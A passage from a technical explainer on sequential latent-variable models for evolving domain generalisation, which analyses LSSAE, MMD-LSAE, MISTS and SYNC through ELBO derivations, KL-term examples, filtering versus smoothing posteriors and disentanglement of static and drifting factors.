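$$h_t = \mathrm{LSTM}(h_{t-1}, z^w_{t-1}), \qquad z^w_t \sim N\big(\mu(h_t),\,\sigma^2(h_t)\big), \qquad z^w_0 = 0.$$

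Such a network can in principle imitate any of the three simple priors over the length of the training data, but its forecasts beyond that are harder to predict. The ten training domains of rotated digits form a single history with nine transitions, and many LSTMs would fit those nine about equally well but forecast the tenth differently. The numbers in an LSTM's memory also stay between −1 and 1, so a latent value that would have to keep growing will probably flatten out at some point. A constant-velocity prior is much less flexible, but its forecast follows directly from its assumption.

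### In what sense the model is Markov

A Markov prior depends only on the previous state. Qin and colleagues describe their drifting factors as Markov chains, but their formula conditions on all the earlier states, $z_{<t}$. The LSTM's memory summarises that history. The pair $(h_t, z_t)$ is Markov, since the next pair depends only on the current one, but $z_t$ alone is not. *Dynamical Variational Autoencoders* (2020), a review of such models, calls this type of prior "infinite-order Markovian" and notes that a network's internal state can hide longer dependencies.

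The constant-velocity model works in the same way. An angle of 90° does not determine the next angle, because the digit could be turning either way, but an angle and a velocity together do. The yearbook portraits give a realistic example, because smile width rose, dipped in the 1960s and then rose again. Some widths must therefore have occurred in all three phases. A Markov prior on smile width alone would make the same forecast from such a width each time. A prior with a memory can distinguish the phases if the training data contain enough turning points.

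### The label factor

The other drifting factor, $z^v_t$, is categorical. It takes one of a fixed number of values, and an LSTM outputs the probability of each. Qin and colleagues intend it to encode changes in, for example, the proportion of each class. They suggest that a categorical variable suits this better than a Gaussian one because information about classes is discrete.

The design of the classifier limits what this factor can do. The classifier is a single linear layer that takes $z^c$ and $z^v_t$ as its inputs. If it receives them side by side, the score for class $k$ has the form

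$$s_k = a_k^\top z^c + b_k^\top z^v_t + d_k.$$

The label factor adds the same amount to a class's score for every example in the period. This is the right correction for label shift. When a disease goes from 1% to 10% of patients, each patient's odds of having it rise 11-fold, with or without a given symptom. But the weights $a_k$ on the static features never change, so the label factor can make a class more or less likely overall without being able to rotate the boundary between classes. It also cannot reverse the labels, a change that LSSAE handled badly in one synthetic test.

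Qin and colleagues tested the label factor on PowerSupply, a set of hourly records from an Italian electricity company. The task is to tell from the power supply whether a record dates from before or after noon.

| Label factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.7% |
| Gaussian prior, learned | 70.1% |
| Uniform prior, fixed | 71.0% |
| Categorical prior, learned | 71.1% |

The scores differ by at most one percentage point. Learning how the labels drift raised accuracy by 0.1 points over the uniform prior, which does not change over time. That is about ten of the roughly 10,000 test records. The margins of error for single target domains are more than a point, and ordinary training on the pooled data also scored 71.0%. The data are a poor test of changing class proportions because every full day has twelve hours of each class.

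### Predicting in an unseen domain

For a new image from a target period, LSSAE predicts the label in three steps:

1. Starting from $z^v_0=0$, the label prior runs forward through all the training periods and on to the target period, drawing a value of $z^v_t$ at each step.
2. The static encoder takes the image and outputs $z^c$.
3. The classifier combines $z^c$ and $z^v_t$ into a prediction.

The usual way to forecast a hidden state, as in a Kalman filter, is to start from the estimate for the last observed period, which uses the data up to then. LSSAE starts from zero instead, so the source labels affect the forecast only through the prior network's trained weights. For a random walk, this would make the forecast much less certain. With the drift and noise of the earlier Kalman example ($q=1$, $r=2$), forecasting three steps beyond ten observed periods gives a variance of about 4 from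 the filter's last estimate, but 13 from a known starting point at period zero.

The learned prior may be much less random than that, but then $z^v_t$ is almost a fixed function of the step number, and the method is close to giving the classifier the date as an extra input. Nasery and colleagues' example showed how that can fail.

None of the three steps uses the input-drift factor $z^w_t$. Only the decoder uses it, and prediction does not need the decoder, so deleting the prior for the angle after training would leave every predicted label unchanged.

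This narrows the claim that the model tracks covariate shift. There is some evidence that the generative part does track it. When Qin and colleagues kept $z^c$ fixed and drew successive values of $z^w_t$ from the prior, the decoder produced the same digit at gradually changing angles, including angles beyond the training range, although image quality suffered. When they kept $z^w_t$ fixed and varied $z^c$, the decoder produced different digits at the same angle. These are a few example images rather than a measurement, but they suggest that $z^w_t$ does contain the angle.

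The classifier benefits from this only indirectly. During training, the decoder can get the angle from $z^w_t$, so storing it in $z^c$ is less useful. Ideally, the static encoder then gives a digit the same code at any angle. At 150°, however, the encoder must do this for images unlike any in its training data, and it receives neither the date nor the forecast angle. In its handling of the inputs, LSSAE resembles methods for ordinary domain generalisation, which also classify with supposedly stable features.

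Some digits are hard to identify without knowing how far they have been rotated. A 6 turned by 180° looks much like an upright 9, so an encoder that receives only the image has to give both nearly the same code. A classifier that also had the angle could tell them apart. LSSAE was more accurate than ordinary training at 130° (64.1% vs. 56.8%) but less accurate at 180° (40.4% vs. 43.6%). Confusion between such digits may partly explain why it did worse at 180°, though the overall scores are not enough to confirm this.

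The classifier can use the forecast in at least two ways. Qin and colleagues suggest using the generated images as extra training data for future domains. MISTS, by Xie and colleagues, gives the drifting features directly to the classifier.

### Ancestry in models of sequences

LSSAE builds on models of medical records, video and speech. Krishnan and colleagues kept the structure of the Kalman filter but replaced its linear transition and observation rules with neural networks, and trained the result as a variational autoencoder. They applied it to sequences of noisy, rotated digits and to the records of 8,000 diabetic and pre-diabetic patients over 4.5 years. Their latent state is strictly Markov and has to hold all the information about a patient or digit, so each transition must preserve whatever is permanent.

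Li and Mandt (2018), in *Disentangled Sequential Autoencoder*, moved the permanent content into a variable of its own, $f$:

$$p(x_{1:T},z_{1:T},f) = p(f)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(z_t\mid z_{<t})\,p(x_t\mid z_t,f).$$

The input half of LSSAE has the same form, including the starting value $z_0=0$. Qin and colleagues added the half that generates labels.

The separation worked well in Li and Mandt's tests. In one, they encoded a cartoon character's $f$ from an eight-frame clip and replaced its movements with random ones. The hairstyle changed in 0.06% of cases and the skin colour in 4%. In another, they used the codes to verify speakers' identities from recordings. The error rate was 4.8% with a 16-dimensional static code and 17.8% with the dynamic code. The static code should give the lower error rate if the speaker's identity is mostly in $f$.

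They also compared random transitions with deterministic ones, in which a single latent variable at the start fixes the whole movement. On simulated videos of a ball bouncing in an irregular polygon, the model with random transitions predicted missing frames more accurately. Its advantage was largest when only a few frames were missing. A deterministic model has to encode the entire path in one variable, and small errors in that variable grow over time.

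These results do not carry over directly to drifting domains. A video shows one character in several poses, and all the frames share a single $f$, which therefore cannot easily encode the pose. In the rotated digits, each handwritten digit appears at only one angle and has its own static code, so that code could also encode the angle. Li and Mandt's other safeguard was to give $z_t$ few dimensions, too few to also encode permanent content. Qin and colleagues report that this was not enough in their setting, so they added a constraint that keeps successive estimates of the drifting factors close together.

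Li and Mandt's and Krishnan and colleagues' transition models could also learn from many histories, because the former had clips of 1,000 characters for training and validation and the latter had thousands of patients. A drifting dataset usually provides only one history.

*Contrastively Disentangled Sequential Variational Autoencoder* (2021) assumes, as LSSAE does, that the static and dynamic factors are independent. *Sequential Representation Learning via Static-Dynamic Conditional Disentanglement* (2024) instead lets the dynamic factors depend on the static ones. This could matter for the yearbooks, because hairstyles presumably changed in different ways for men and women, and a single drifting state generated without regard to gender would describe neither group well.

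### The 2023 extension

*Evolving Domain Generalization via Latent Structure-Aware Sequential Autoencoder* (Qin, Wang and Li, 2023), the journal version, introduces MMD-LSAE, which builds on the same architecture but changes how training matches the latent codes to their priors. LSSAE's KL term compares each example's approximate posterior with the prior, whereas MMD-LSAE compares the codes of many examples together, the "aggregated posterior" $q(z)$.

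The reason for the change is visible in a standard identity. Averaged over the data, the individual KL terms are

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z))\big] = I(x;z) + \mathrm{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)),$$

where the mutual information $I(x;z)$ measures how much the code reveals about the input. Minimising the left-hand side therefore also discourages informative codes. In the extreme case, known as posterior collapse, every input gets the same code distribution, the prior itself. The KL term is then zero and the code is useless. *Gromov-Wasserstein Autoencoders* (2022) explains that matching only the aggregate alleviates this problem.

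Suppose the prior is a standard Gaussian and there are two equally common kinds of image. The encoder gives one kind a Gaussian code with mean −0.9 and the other a Gaussian code with mean 0.9, both with variance 0.19. Each code has a KL divergence of 0.83 from the prior. The mixture of the two codes has mean 0 and variance 1, like the prior, and differs from it only in shape. Matching the mixture to the prior therefore penalises this useful encoding much less than matching each code separately.

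To compare the two distributions, MMD-LSAE uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(q,p) = \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z,u)] + \mathbb{E}[k(u,u')].$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are independent draws from $q$, $u$ and $u'$ are independent draws from $p$, and $k$ is a similarity score that is high for nearby points. If $q$ and $p$ are the same, a draw from $q$ and a draw from $p$ are on average as similar as two draws from either one, and the expression is zero. The technique comes from an earlier autoencoder, *InfoVAE* (2017), whose MMD variant matched or beat the alternatives in that paper's tests.

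Qin and colleagues prove that MMD-LSAE implicitly favours high mutual information, and they also say in the notes to their code that it makes training more stable. Higher mutual information may not improve separation, though, because a static code that contains more information about an image may also contain more about its angle. Whether the new objective discourages this depends on how training groups the examples. If training matches the static codes to the prior separately in each domain, it penalises codes that contain the angle, because their distribution at 0° differs from their distribution at 90°. If it pools the domains first, that difference can disappear.

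## Approximating the posterior at each time step

Training such a model means finding the networks that maximise $\log p(D_{1:T})$, the log-likelihood of all the inputs and labels in the source data. Computing it exactly would require summing over every possible history of the drifting states, combined with every possible static code for every example. The ELBO avoids this sum, as it does in an ordinary variational autoencoder, but here it has to cover a sequence of linked states.

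### From the log-likelihood to a sum over time

Let $Z$ stand for all the latent variables: both drifting factors in every period and the static code of every example. The log-likelihood is

$$\log p(D_{1:T}) = \log \int p(D_{1:T},Z)\,dZ.$$

Multiplying and dividing by a distribution $q(Z)$ turns the integral into an expectation:

$$\log p(D_{1:T}) = \log \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{p(D_{1:T},Z)}{q(Z)}\right].$$

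The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

$$\log p(D_{1:T}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D_{1:T},Z) - \log q(Z)\big].$$

The two sides differ by exactly $\mathrm{KL}(q(Z)\,\|\,p(Z\mid D_{1:T}))$.

The next step needs a form for $q$. LSSAE uses

$$q(Z) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} q(z^w_t\mid z^w_{<t},x_t)\;q(z^v_t\mid z^v_{<t},y_t)\prod_{i=1}^{n_t} q(z^c_{t,i}\mid x_{t,i}),$$

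where $x_t$ and $y_t$ are the inputs and labels of period $t$. The joint distribution $p(D_{1:T},Z)$ is also a product over periods, so taking logarithms turns both into sums. Pairing each prior with its approximate posterior then gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big\{ &\sum_i \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(x_{t,i}\mid z^c_{t,i},z^w_t)\big] && \text{(reconstruction)}\\
+ &\sum_i \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(y_{t,i}\mid z^c_{t,i},z^v_t)\big] && \text{(classification)}\\
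- &\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z^c_{t,i}\mid x_{t,i})\,\|\,p(z^c)\big) && \text{(static codes)}\\
- &\;\mathbb{E}_q\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z^w_t\mid z^w_{<t},x_t)\,\|\,p(z^w_t\mid z^w_{<t})\big) && \text{(state of the inputs)}\\
- &\;\mathbb{E}_q\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z^v_t\mid z^v_{<t},y_t)\,\|\,p(z^v_t\mid z^v_{<t})\big)\Big\} && \text{(state of the labels)}
\end{aligned}$$

The expectations in the last two lines are over the earlier states, on which both the prior and the posterior depend. In practice, we sample a history during training and compute its KL terms. *Structured Inference Networks for Nonlinear State Space Models* (Krishnan, Shalit and Sontag, 2016) explains that splitting the KL divergence by time step helps because each step compares two Gaussians, for which there is an exact formula. The divergence for the whole history has no such formula, and estimating it from samples would make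 the gradients noisier.

Qin and colleagues count the static KL term once for the whole series in their main text and once per period in their appendix. If every example has its own static code, the term should appear in the sum once per example, as above.

Their Theorem 3.1 gives the corresponding bound for a stationary environment:

$$\begin{aligned}\log p(x,y) \ge\; &\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(x\mid z^c,z^w) + \log p(y\mid z^c,z^v)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(q(z^c\mid x)\,\|\,p(z^c))\\ &- \mathrm{KL}(q(z^w\mid x)\,\|\,p(z^w)) - \mathrm{KL}(q(z^v\mid y)\,\|\,p(z^v)).\end{aligned}$$

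Theorem 3.2, the sequential version, replaces $p(z^w)$ with $p(z^w_t\mid z^w_{<t})$, does the same for $z^v$, and sums over the periods. The encoders for the drifting factors also receive the earlier states, but in the generative model only the priors change. That change alone makes the order of the domains matter, because a shuffled history is harder to predict and its KL terms are larger. With fixed priors, shuffling the domains would leave the total unchanged, as it does in ERM.

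### What one KL term measures

For two Gaussians the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(N(m_1,s_1^2)\,\|\,N(m_2,s_2^2)\big) = \ln\frac{s_2}{s_1} + \frac{s_1^2+(m_1-m_2)^2}{2s_2^2} - \frac12.$$

Suppose the approximate posterior in some period is $N(1.2,\,0.25)$, where 0.25 is the variance, and the transition prior is $N(1,\,1)$. The KL term is then $0.693 + 0.145 - 0.5$, or about 0.34 nats. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Only 0.02 of this comes from the difference in means, and the rest comes from the posterior being narrower than the prior.

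| Prior for this step | KL from the posterior $N(1.2,\,0.25)$ |
|---|---|
| $N(0,1)$, a fixed standard prior | 1.04 |
| $N(1,1)$ | 0.34 |
| $N(1,\,0.25)$ | 0.08 |
| $N(1,\,0.01)$ | 12.4 |

Training adjusts the prior networks as well as the encoders, and the priors learn the drift through these terms. A term is small when the forecast is close to the encoder's estimate and suitably uncertain, but very large if the forecast is almost as close and far too certain. Training can also shrink the term in a less useful way, by moving the encoder's estimates towards the forecast and away from the data.

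### Filtering and smoothing

Like the Kalman filter, the approximate posterior $q(z^w_t\mid z^w_{<t},x_t)$ combines a prediction from the earlier states with a correction from the current data. A filtering estimate uses data only up to time $t$, while a smoothing estimate also uses later data. For example, a filter would estimate the fashion of 1962 from portraits taken up to that year, and a smoother would also use later ones.

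The ELBO equals the log-likelihood only if $q$ is the exact posterior given all the data, which is a smoothing distribution. For a model with Markov transitions, Krishnan and colleagues show that it has the form

$$p(z_{1:T}\mid x_{1:T}) = p(z_1\mid x_{1:T})\prod_{t=2}^{T} p(z_t\mid z_{t-1},x_t,\ldots,x_T).$$

Once $z_{t-1}$ is fixed, earlier observations give no further information about $z_t$, but later ones do, because $z_t$ influences $z_{t+1}$, which influences $x_{t+1}$. In LSSAE the transition depends on all the earlier states, so we condition on $z_{<t}$ instead of $z_{t-1}$, but later observations are still informative for the same reason. MISTS and SYNC (the method of He and colleagues) use the same filtering form as LSSAE.

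Bayer, Soelch and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models*, call the resulting loss the "conditioning gap". If $q$ receives only part of the data, $C$, it has to give the same answer for every possible value of the missing part, $\bar C$. The ELBO is then highest for

$$q^*(z) \propto \exp\big(\mathbb{E}_{\bar C\mid C}[\log p(z\mid C,\bar C)]\big),$$

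whereas the correct filtering distribution is the plain average $\mathbb{E}_{\bar C\mid C}[p(z\mid C,\bar C)]$. Averaging the logarithms amounts to multiplying the distributions. A value of $z$ then has to be plausible under all possible futures, while in a plain average one is enough. If the possible futures point to two widely separated values, $q^*$ is a narrow peak between them, where the true state almost never lies.

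In the earlier random walk ($q=1$, $r=2$), if $z_{t-1}$ is known exactly, the variance of $z_t$ is 0.67 given only the current measurement and 0.50 given all later measurements as well. The best approximate posterior that receives only the current measurement has the filter's mean but the smoother's variance of 0.50, so it is overconfident. The resulting gap is about 0.17 nats for this step, and a larger encoder would not reduce it.

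Krishnan and colleagues measured the effect on four collections of polyphonic music, with each piece encoded as piano notes. They trained the same kind of generative model with several approximate posteriors and compared the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) on held-out pieces.

| What the posterior for $z_t$ receives | JSB | Nottingham | Piano | Musedata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous state, current and later data | 6.605 | 3.136 | 8.471 | 7.280 |
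| Previous state, all data | 6.632 | 3.251 | 8.406 | 7.127 |
| Previous state, current and earlier data | 7.020 | 3.446 | 9.375 | 8.301 |
| All data, no previous state | 6.701 | 3.273 | 9.188 | 8.760 |

The filtering posterior in the third row is closest to LSSAE's, and it scores 6–14% worse than the posterior in the first row. The first two rows have similar scores, as expected from the formula, because earlier data are redundant once the previous state is available.

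Bayer and colleagues generated handwritten digits one row of pixels at a time. The top rows of a 3, an 8, a 9 and a 0 look alike, so the later rows are very informative. Giving the posterior the whole image raised the ELBO substantially, from −98.99 to −88.45 nats. It also made the model generate the digits in closer to equal proportions.

On traffic speeds near Seattle, the filtering posterior scored −2.97 on the test set and the full posterior scored −2.78. A compromise that used the first seven measurements to estimate the starting state, then worked as a filter, did as well as the full posterior, with −2.75. When the models forecast the rest of a day from its first 12 measurements, the model trained with the pure filter gave forecasts that were too narrow.

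Bayer and colleagues note that the gap vanishes if the transitions are deterministic or if the current data already determine the state. The second condition may nearly hold for drifting domains if the model pools all the data from a period. In the random-walk example, replacing a single measurement with the average of 100 lowers $r$ from 2 to 0.02 and the gap from 0.17 to 0.01 nats. Likewise, a single rotated digit might leave the angle very uncertain, but a hundred should determine it fairly precisely.

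A filter is the only option for a live estimate, because the later data do not exist yet. That is a reason to use one in MISTS, which computes the drifting features of a test image from the image itself. LSSAE, however, makes its predictions without the encoders for the drifting factors, so it could use a smoothing posterior in training without changing how it predicts.

LSSAE's approximate posterior also leaves out some dependencies within a period. For example, the same image could show an upright 6 or an upside-down 9. In the exact posterior, the angle depends on the digit, and is near 0° for a 6 and near 180° for a 9. LSSAE estimates the digit and the angle separately, so it cannot represent this dependence. The label would resolve the ambiguity, but the angle encoder does not receive it. The appendix by Qin and colleagues also writes the exact posterior as a product of separate factors,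 which does not follow from their generative model.

### One state per domain or one per example

In the joint distributions for LSSAE and MISTS, all the examples in a domain share one drifting factor. The training procedures work differently. LSSAE takes the same number of examples from each domain and strings them together into sequences, perhaps a 7 at 0°, then a 2 at 10°, then a 4 at 20°. The images in a sequence are unrelated, and each gets its own estimate of the drifting state. Xie and colleagues also compute a posterior for each example, and their derivation then averages these over the domain:

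$$q(z_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q(z_t\mid x_{t,i}).$$

This average is not the posterior of a shared state. A posterior combines the evidence from all the examples and becomes narrower as their number grows. An average of separate posteriors does not. In the random-walk example with 100 measurements in one period, the variances are:

| Distribution of the state | Variance |
|---|---|
| Posterior from one measurement | 0.67 |
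| Posterior from all 100 measurements | 0.02 |
| Average of the 100 separate posteriors | 0.89 |

The choice also affects whether the drifting factor can encode which digit a particular image shows. The written model prevents this leakage because the whole domain shares one state, but the training procedure allows it by giving each image a separate value.

The total KL penalty on the state also depends on whether the objective counts the KL term once per domain or once per image. The rotated-digit dataset has about 3,700 images per domain, so a term of 0.34 nats is negligible in the first case but not in the second.

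### A training step

A training step in LSSAE goes as follows.

1. **Sampling the data.** The procedure takes a batch of equal size from every source domain and joins these into one large batch.
2. **Running the priors.** Starting from $z^w_0=0$ and $z^v_0=0$, the two prior networks output a distribution for each period.
3. **Encoding.** The static encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each image's $z^c$. A second encoder of the same design, with its own weights and an added LSTM, does this for $z^w_t$. A third takes the label and outputs probabilities for the categories of $z^v_t$.
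4. **Sampling the latent variables.** The procedure draws a value from each of these distributions.
5. **Decoding and classifying.** The decoder reconstructs the image from $z^c$ and $z^w_t$, and the classifier predicts the label from $z^c$ and $z^v_t$.
6. **Updating.** The procedure computes the loss and adjusts all the networks together. The networks for the drifting factors have a tenth of the learning rate of the others.

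MISTS takes the domains in order and updates its networks after each one.

The sampling in step 4 needs care, because training works by computing how the loss changes with each weight, and a random draw has no such derivative. For Gaussians, the solution is to draw standard Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ and set

$$z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon.$$

With $\mu=1.2$, $\sigma=0.5$ and $\epsilon=-0.4$, we get $z=\mu+\sigma\epsilon=1.0$. The reparameterisation trick uses the fact that, once $\epsilon$ is fixed, $z$ is an ordinary function of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, with derivatives 1 and $\epsilon$.

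The categorical factor $z^v_t$ needs a different method, Gumbel-softmax. For each category $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, the procedure draws noise $g_k=-\ln(-\ln u_k)$, where $u_k$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Picking the category with the largest $\ln\pi_k+g_k$ would be an exact draw, but it would jump abruptly from one category to another. Gumbel-softmax therefore uses a smooth version:

$$z_k = \frac{\exp\big((\ln\pi_k+g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\ln\pi_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

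If two categories have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and noise values 0.2 and 1.5, an exact draw would pick the second category. The smooth version gives them weights of 0.39 and 0.61 at $\tau=1$, and 0.01 and 0.99 at $\tau=0.1$. Lowering $\tau$ brings the weights closer to an exact draw but makes the gradients less stable.

### When the drifting factor absorbs static information

The reconstruction term does not depend on which latent variable holds which information. Xie and colleagues point out that the decoder can rebuild the image equally well if the drifting factor also contains the digit's identity. The static code, which LSSAE's classifier uses, may then lose some of that information. Qin and colleagues suspected that this was why their training was unstable. Making the drifting factors smaller or slowing their learning did not fix the instability.

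They therefore added a temporal smoothness constraint, which limits the change between successive approximate posteriors:

$$\big|\,q(z^w_t\mid z^w_{<t},x_t) - q(z^w_{t-1}\mid z^w_{<t-1},x_{t-1})\,\big| \le \alpha,$$

with $\alpha$ equal to 0.05 or 0.1 depending on the dataset, and the same constraint on $z^v_t$. The unrelated images in each sequence probably help here. A state that contained the digit's identity would have to jump as the sequence went from a 7 to a 2, whereas the angle changes by only 10°.

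Qin and colleagues tested the constraint on the rotated digits and on Caltran, a set of traffic-camera images. They measured how much test accuracy varied over the last five epochs, or passes through the data.

| Dataset | Constraint | Variance of accuracy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | No | 3.6 | 45.5% |
| Rotated digits | Yes | 0.4 | 46.4% |
| Caltran | No | 10.0 | 69.9% |
| Caltran | Yes | 4.7 | 70.6% |

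With the constraint, the standard deviation of the fluctuations fell from 1.9 to 0.6 percentage points on the digits and from 3.2 to 2.2 on Caltran. Accuracy rose by 0.9 and 0.7 points, but these gains are smaller than the fluctuations without the constraint, so they could depend on the epoch at which training stopped. The experiment is therefore better evidence for steadier training than for higher accuracy. It does not measure whether static information had leaked into the drifting factors.

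Xie and colleagues object that the constraint also limits what the drifting factor can legitimately represent, so the factor fails to capture complex dynamics. The clearest case is a sudden real change, when the state has to jump but the constraint works against it. They, and later He and colleagues, instead penalise the information shared by the static and drifting factors.

### When the decoder makes no use of it

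The opposite failure is posterior collapse, in which the approximate posterior for a drifting factor equals the transition prior regardless of the data, and the decoder's output does not depend on the state. LSSAE is at risk because its decoder could get the angle from the static code instead.

The ELBO gives some protection against this. In the KL table above, encoding a value as $N(1.2,\,0.25)$ adds a KL of 1.04 nats under the fixed standard prior of the static code, but 0.34 nats under a transition prior that predicts $N(1,1)$. Storing predictable information in the drifting factor therefore incurs a smaller penalty. But the transition prior predicts poorly early in training, and by the time it improves, the decoder may already depend on the static code. A common remedy is to phase in the KL terms. Krishnan and colleagues raised the weight on these terms from 0 to 1 over 5,000 updates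 and got better results on the music data.

Collapse can also follow from giving the encoder too little data. An example by Bayer and colleagues has observations $x$ with variance 1 and the model

$$x = az + \text{noise}, \qquad z\sim N(0,1),$$

where the noise has variance 0.1. The correct value is $a=\sqrt{0.9}$, since $a^2+0.1$ must equal 1. Now suppose that the approximate posterior receives no data at all and has to be the same for every $x$. They note that the correct $a$ no longer maximises the ELBO. Working it out, the best achievable ELBO is a constant minus $\tfrac12\ln(1+10a^2)$, which is highest at $a=0$. Training would therefore remove the latent variable from the model and leave it with a variance of 0.1 for data whose variance is 1. LSSAE's encoders do receive the current data, so this is an extreme case.

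In a sequential model, the KL term can be near zero without posterior collapse. If the digits turn by exactly 10° per step and the prior has learned this, the posterior will match the prior even when the decoder uses the latent state. A better test for collapse is to change the state and check whether the decoder's output changes. LSSAE passed an informal version of this test, since its generated digits turned as $z^w_t$ changed. The evidence that its label factor avoided collapse is weaker, because that factor had only a small effect on accuracy on PowerSupply.

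### How far the bound supports the method

Qin and colleagues state in Theorem 3.2 that LSSAE's training objective is equivalent to the ELBO, but this is true only if every KL term has weight 1 and there is no smoothness constraint. They adjusted the weights for each dataset and found that balancing the terms improved the results. They set all the weights to 1 for only two of their eight datasets, Caltran and the synthetic Circle.

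The static KL term has weight 2 for the rotated digits. This makes the objective smaller, so it is still a lower bound, but a looser one. The smoothness penalty has the same effect. For the yearbook portraits the weight is 0.5, which makes the objective larger, so it may no longer be a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Adjusting the weights may well be sensible, but the theorem does not justify the resulting objective.

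A higher ELBO also need not mean a better classifier, because the reconstruction term can easily outweigh the classification term. With ten equally common digits, going from random guessing to certain, correct predictions improves the classification term by 2.3 nats per image. In the row-by-row experiment by Bayer and colleagues, changing the posterior's inputs improved the bound by more than 10 nats per image, all of it from modelling pixels.

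He and colleagues provide a more direct test. When they trained their model on the rotated digits with only the ELBO-type loss, its average accuracy in the future domains was 44.1%, compared with 43.6% for ERM. Fitting the past with a sequential latent-variable model thus improved accuracy by only half a percentage point by itself. Adding the penalties that separate the different kinds of factor raised accuracy to 50.8%.

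The sum in the ELBO ends at $T$, the last training domain. If two transition priors give the same forecasts up to a rotation of 90°, but one continues the rotation beyond that and the other stops, their ELBOs are identical, however tight the bound is. The corresponding theorem by He and colleagues also covers only the distribution of the training domains. The evidence about extrapolation comes from the validation domains, which researchers use to choose between trained models. For the rotated digits, these lie one to three steps after the last training domain, while the target domains lie four to nine steps after it.

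## Separating lasting factors, drifting factors and false cues

The likelihood also does not determine which latent variable holds which information. For example, the drifting factor can encode the digit's identity, because not every part of it has to drift. Its prior can rotate the angle by 10° per step while keeping the mix of digits the same. If each image has its own drifting value, as in LSSAE's training procedure, moving the digit's identity from the static code to the drifting factor need not change the likelihood or the total KL penalty. A classifier that used only the static code would then have to guess the digit.

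Correctly separating lasting factors from drifting ones would still leave false cues, which predict the label in the training data but have no lasting connection to it. MISTS tries to enforce the separation, and SYNC tries both to enforce it and to remove the false cues.

### MISTS and its information terms

MISTS adds three mutual-information terms to the sequential ELBO. For each period, Xie and colleagues maximise

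$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x_t\mid z_c,z_t)] - \alpha\,(\mathrm{KL}_c+\mathrm{KL}_t) + \beta\,\big(I(z_c;x_t)+I(z_t;x_t)-I(z_c;z_t)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_c$ and $\mathrm{KL}_t$ are the usual KL terms for the static and drifting factors. The terms $I(z_c;x_t)$ and $I(z_t;x_t)$ reward codes that reveal a lot about the input. The term $I(z_c;z_t)$ penalises information that appears in both codes. For two Gaussian variables with correlation 0.8 it would be 0.51 nats, and for independent ones it is zero.

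Computing these terms requires the aggregated posteriors $q(z_c)$ and $q(z_t)$, but Xie and colleagues do not name a method for estimating them from a batch. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, the objective simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x_t\mid z_c,z_t)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_c,z_t)\,\|\,p(z_c)\,p(z_t)\big).$$

MISTS therefore matches the codes to the prior in aggregate, much as MMD-LSAE does, but treats the static and drifting codes as a pair.

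The paper presents this expression as a lower bound on the log-likelihood, but it is not one in general. Suppose there are two equally common images, and the encoder maps one to the positive half of a standard Gaussian prior and the other to the negative half. The aggregated codes then match the prior exactly and the decoder can be perfect, so the expression is 0, which is higher than the true log-likelihood of $-\ln 2$ (about −0.69) per image.

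The penalty also misses some of the leaks it is meant to stop. It compares the two codes within a single period, and all the rotated digits in a period have the same angle. A static code that also stored the angle would share no information with the drifting code within that period, because a constant carries no information. Only the requirement that static codes follow the same prior in every period discourages this leak. The penalty also doesn't determine which factors each code stores. If the drifting code stored the digit and the static code stored only stroke thickness, the two could be nearly independent and still informative.

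The classifier receives both codes side by side, together with a categorical variable $w_t$ that plays the role of LSSAE's label factor. For a test image, the encoders compute $z_c$ and $z_t$, and an LSTM forecasts $w_t$ from the past. Xie and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn and measured accuracy on the future rotated digits:

| Classifier uses | Information terms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
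| Static and drifting codes, $w_t$ | Yes | 47.5 ± 1.3% |
| Static and drifting codes | Yes | 42.1 ± 1.3% |
| Static code, $w_t$ | Yes | 45.7 ± 1.1% |
| Static code, $w_t$ | No | 44.3 ± 1.4% |
| Drifting code, $w_t$ | Yes | 10.2 ± 0.2% |
| Drifting code, $w_t$ | No | 11.4 ± 0.4% |

No row keeps both codes and $w_t$ but drops the information terms, so the experiment does not show how much the separation adds to the full method. With the static code alone, the separation adds 1.4 points, about the size of the margins of error. Without the information terms, the drifting code alone reaches 11.4%, barely above chance. It should have done better if much of the digit's identity had leaked into it, although this test would not detect leaked information that fails to carry over to new angles.

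Removing $w_t$ lowers performance by 5.4 points, compared with 1.8 for removing the drifting code. Such a large effect is odd because the proportions of the digits do not drift. Perhaps the features still contain some information about the angle, and the classifier has to change with it.

### Daylight and the traffic camera

SYNC's motivating example is the Caltran traffic camera, where daylight predicts vehicles in the training images. He et al. found that LSSAE tended to label daytime images "car" and night-time images "no car".

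Suppose half of the images contain a vehicle. Of those, 80% were taken in daytime, and 80% of the others were taken at night. The rule "daylight means a vehicle" is right 80% of the time. If night traffic later increases until only half of the vehicle images are from daytime, the rule's accuracy falls to 65%. A classifier that recognises the vehicles themselves would be unaffected.

Separating static from drifting factors does not help here. Daylight drifts, so even a perfect separation would put it in the drifting code, which MISTS passes to its classifier. The theorem behind MISTS also supports using it, because daylight lowers the error in any period where its relation to the label is known.

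SYNC therefore divides the static and drifting factors further into those that determine the label and those that only accompany it. Its causal graph has one background variable, $G$, that stays the same over time and another, $L$, that changes. They give rise to five factors, which the last column illustrates for the camera.

| Factor | Comes from | Affects | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static cause, $Z_c^{st}$ | $G$ | Image and label | The shape of a vehicle |
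| Static spurious factor, $Z_s^{st}$ | $G$ | Image | Buildings beside the road |
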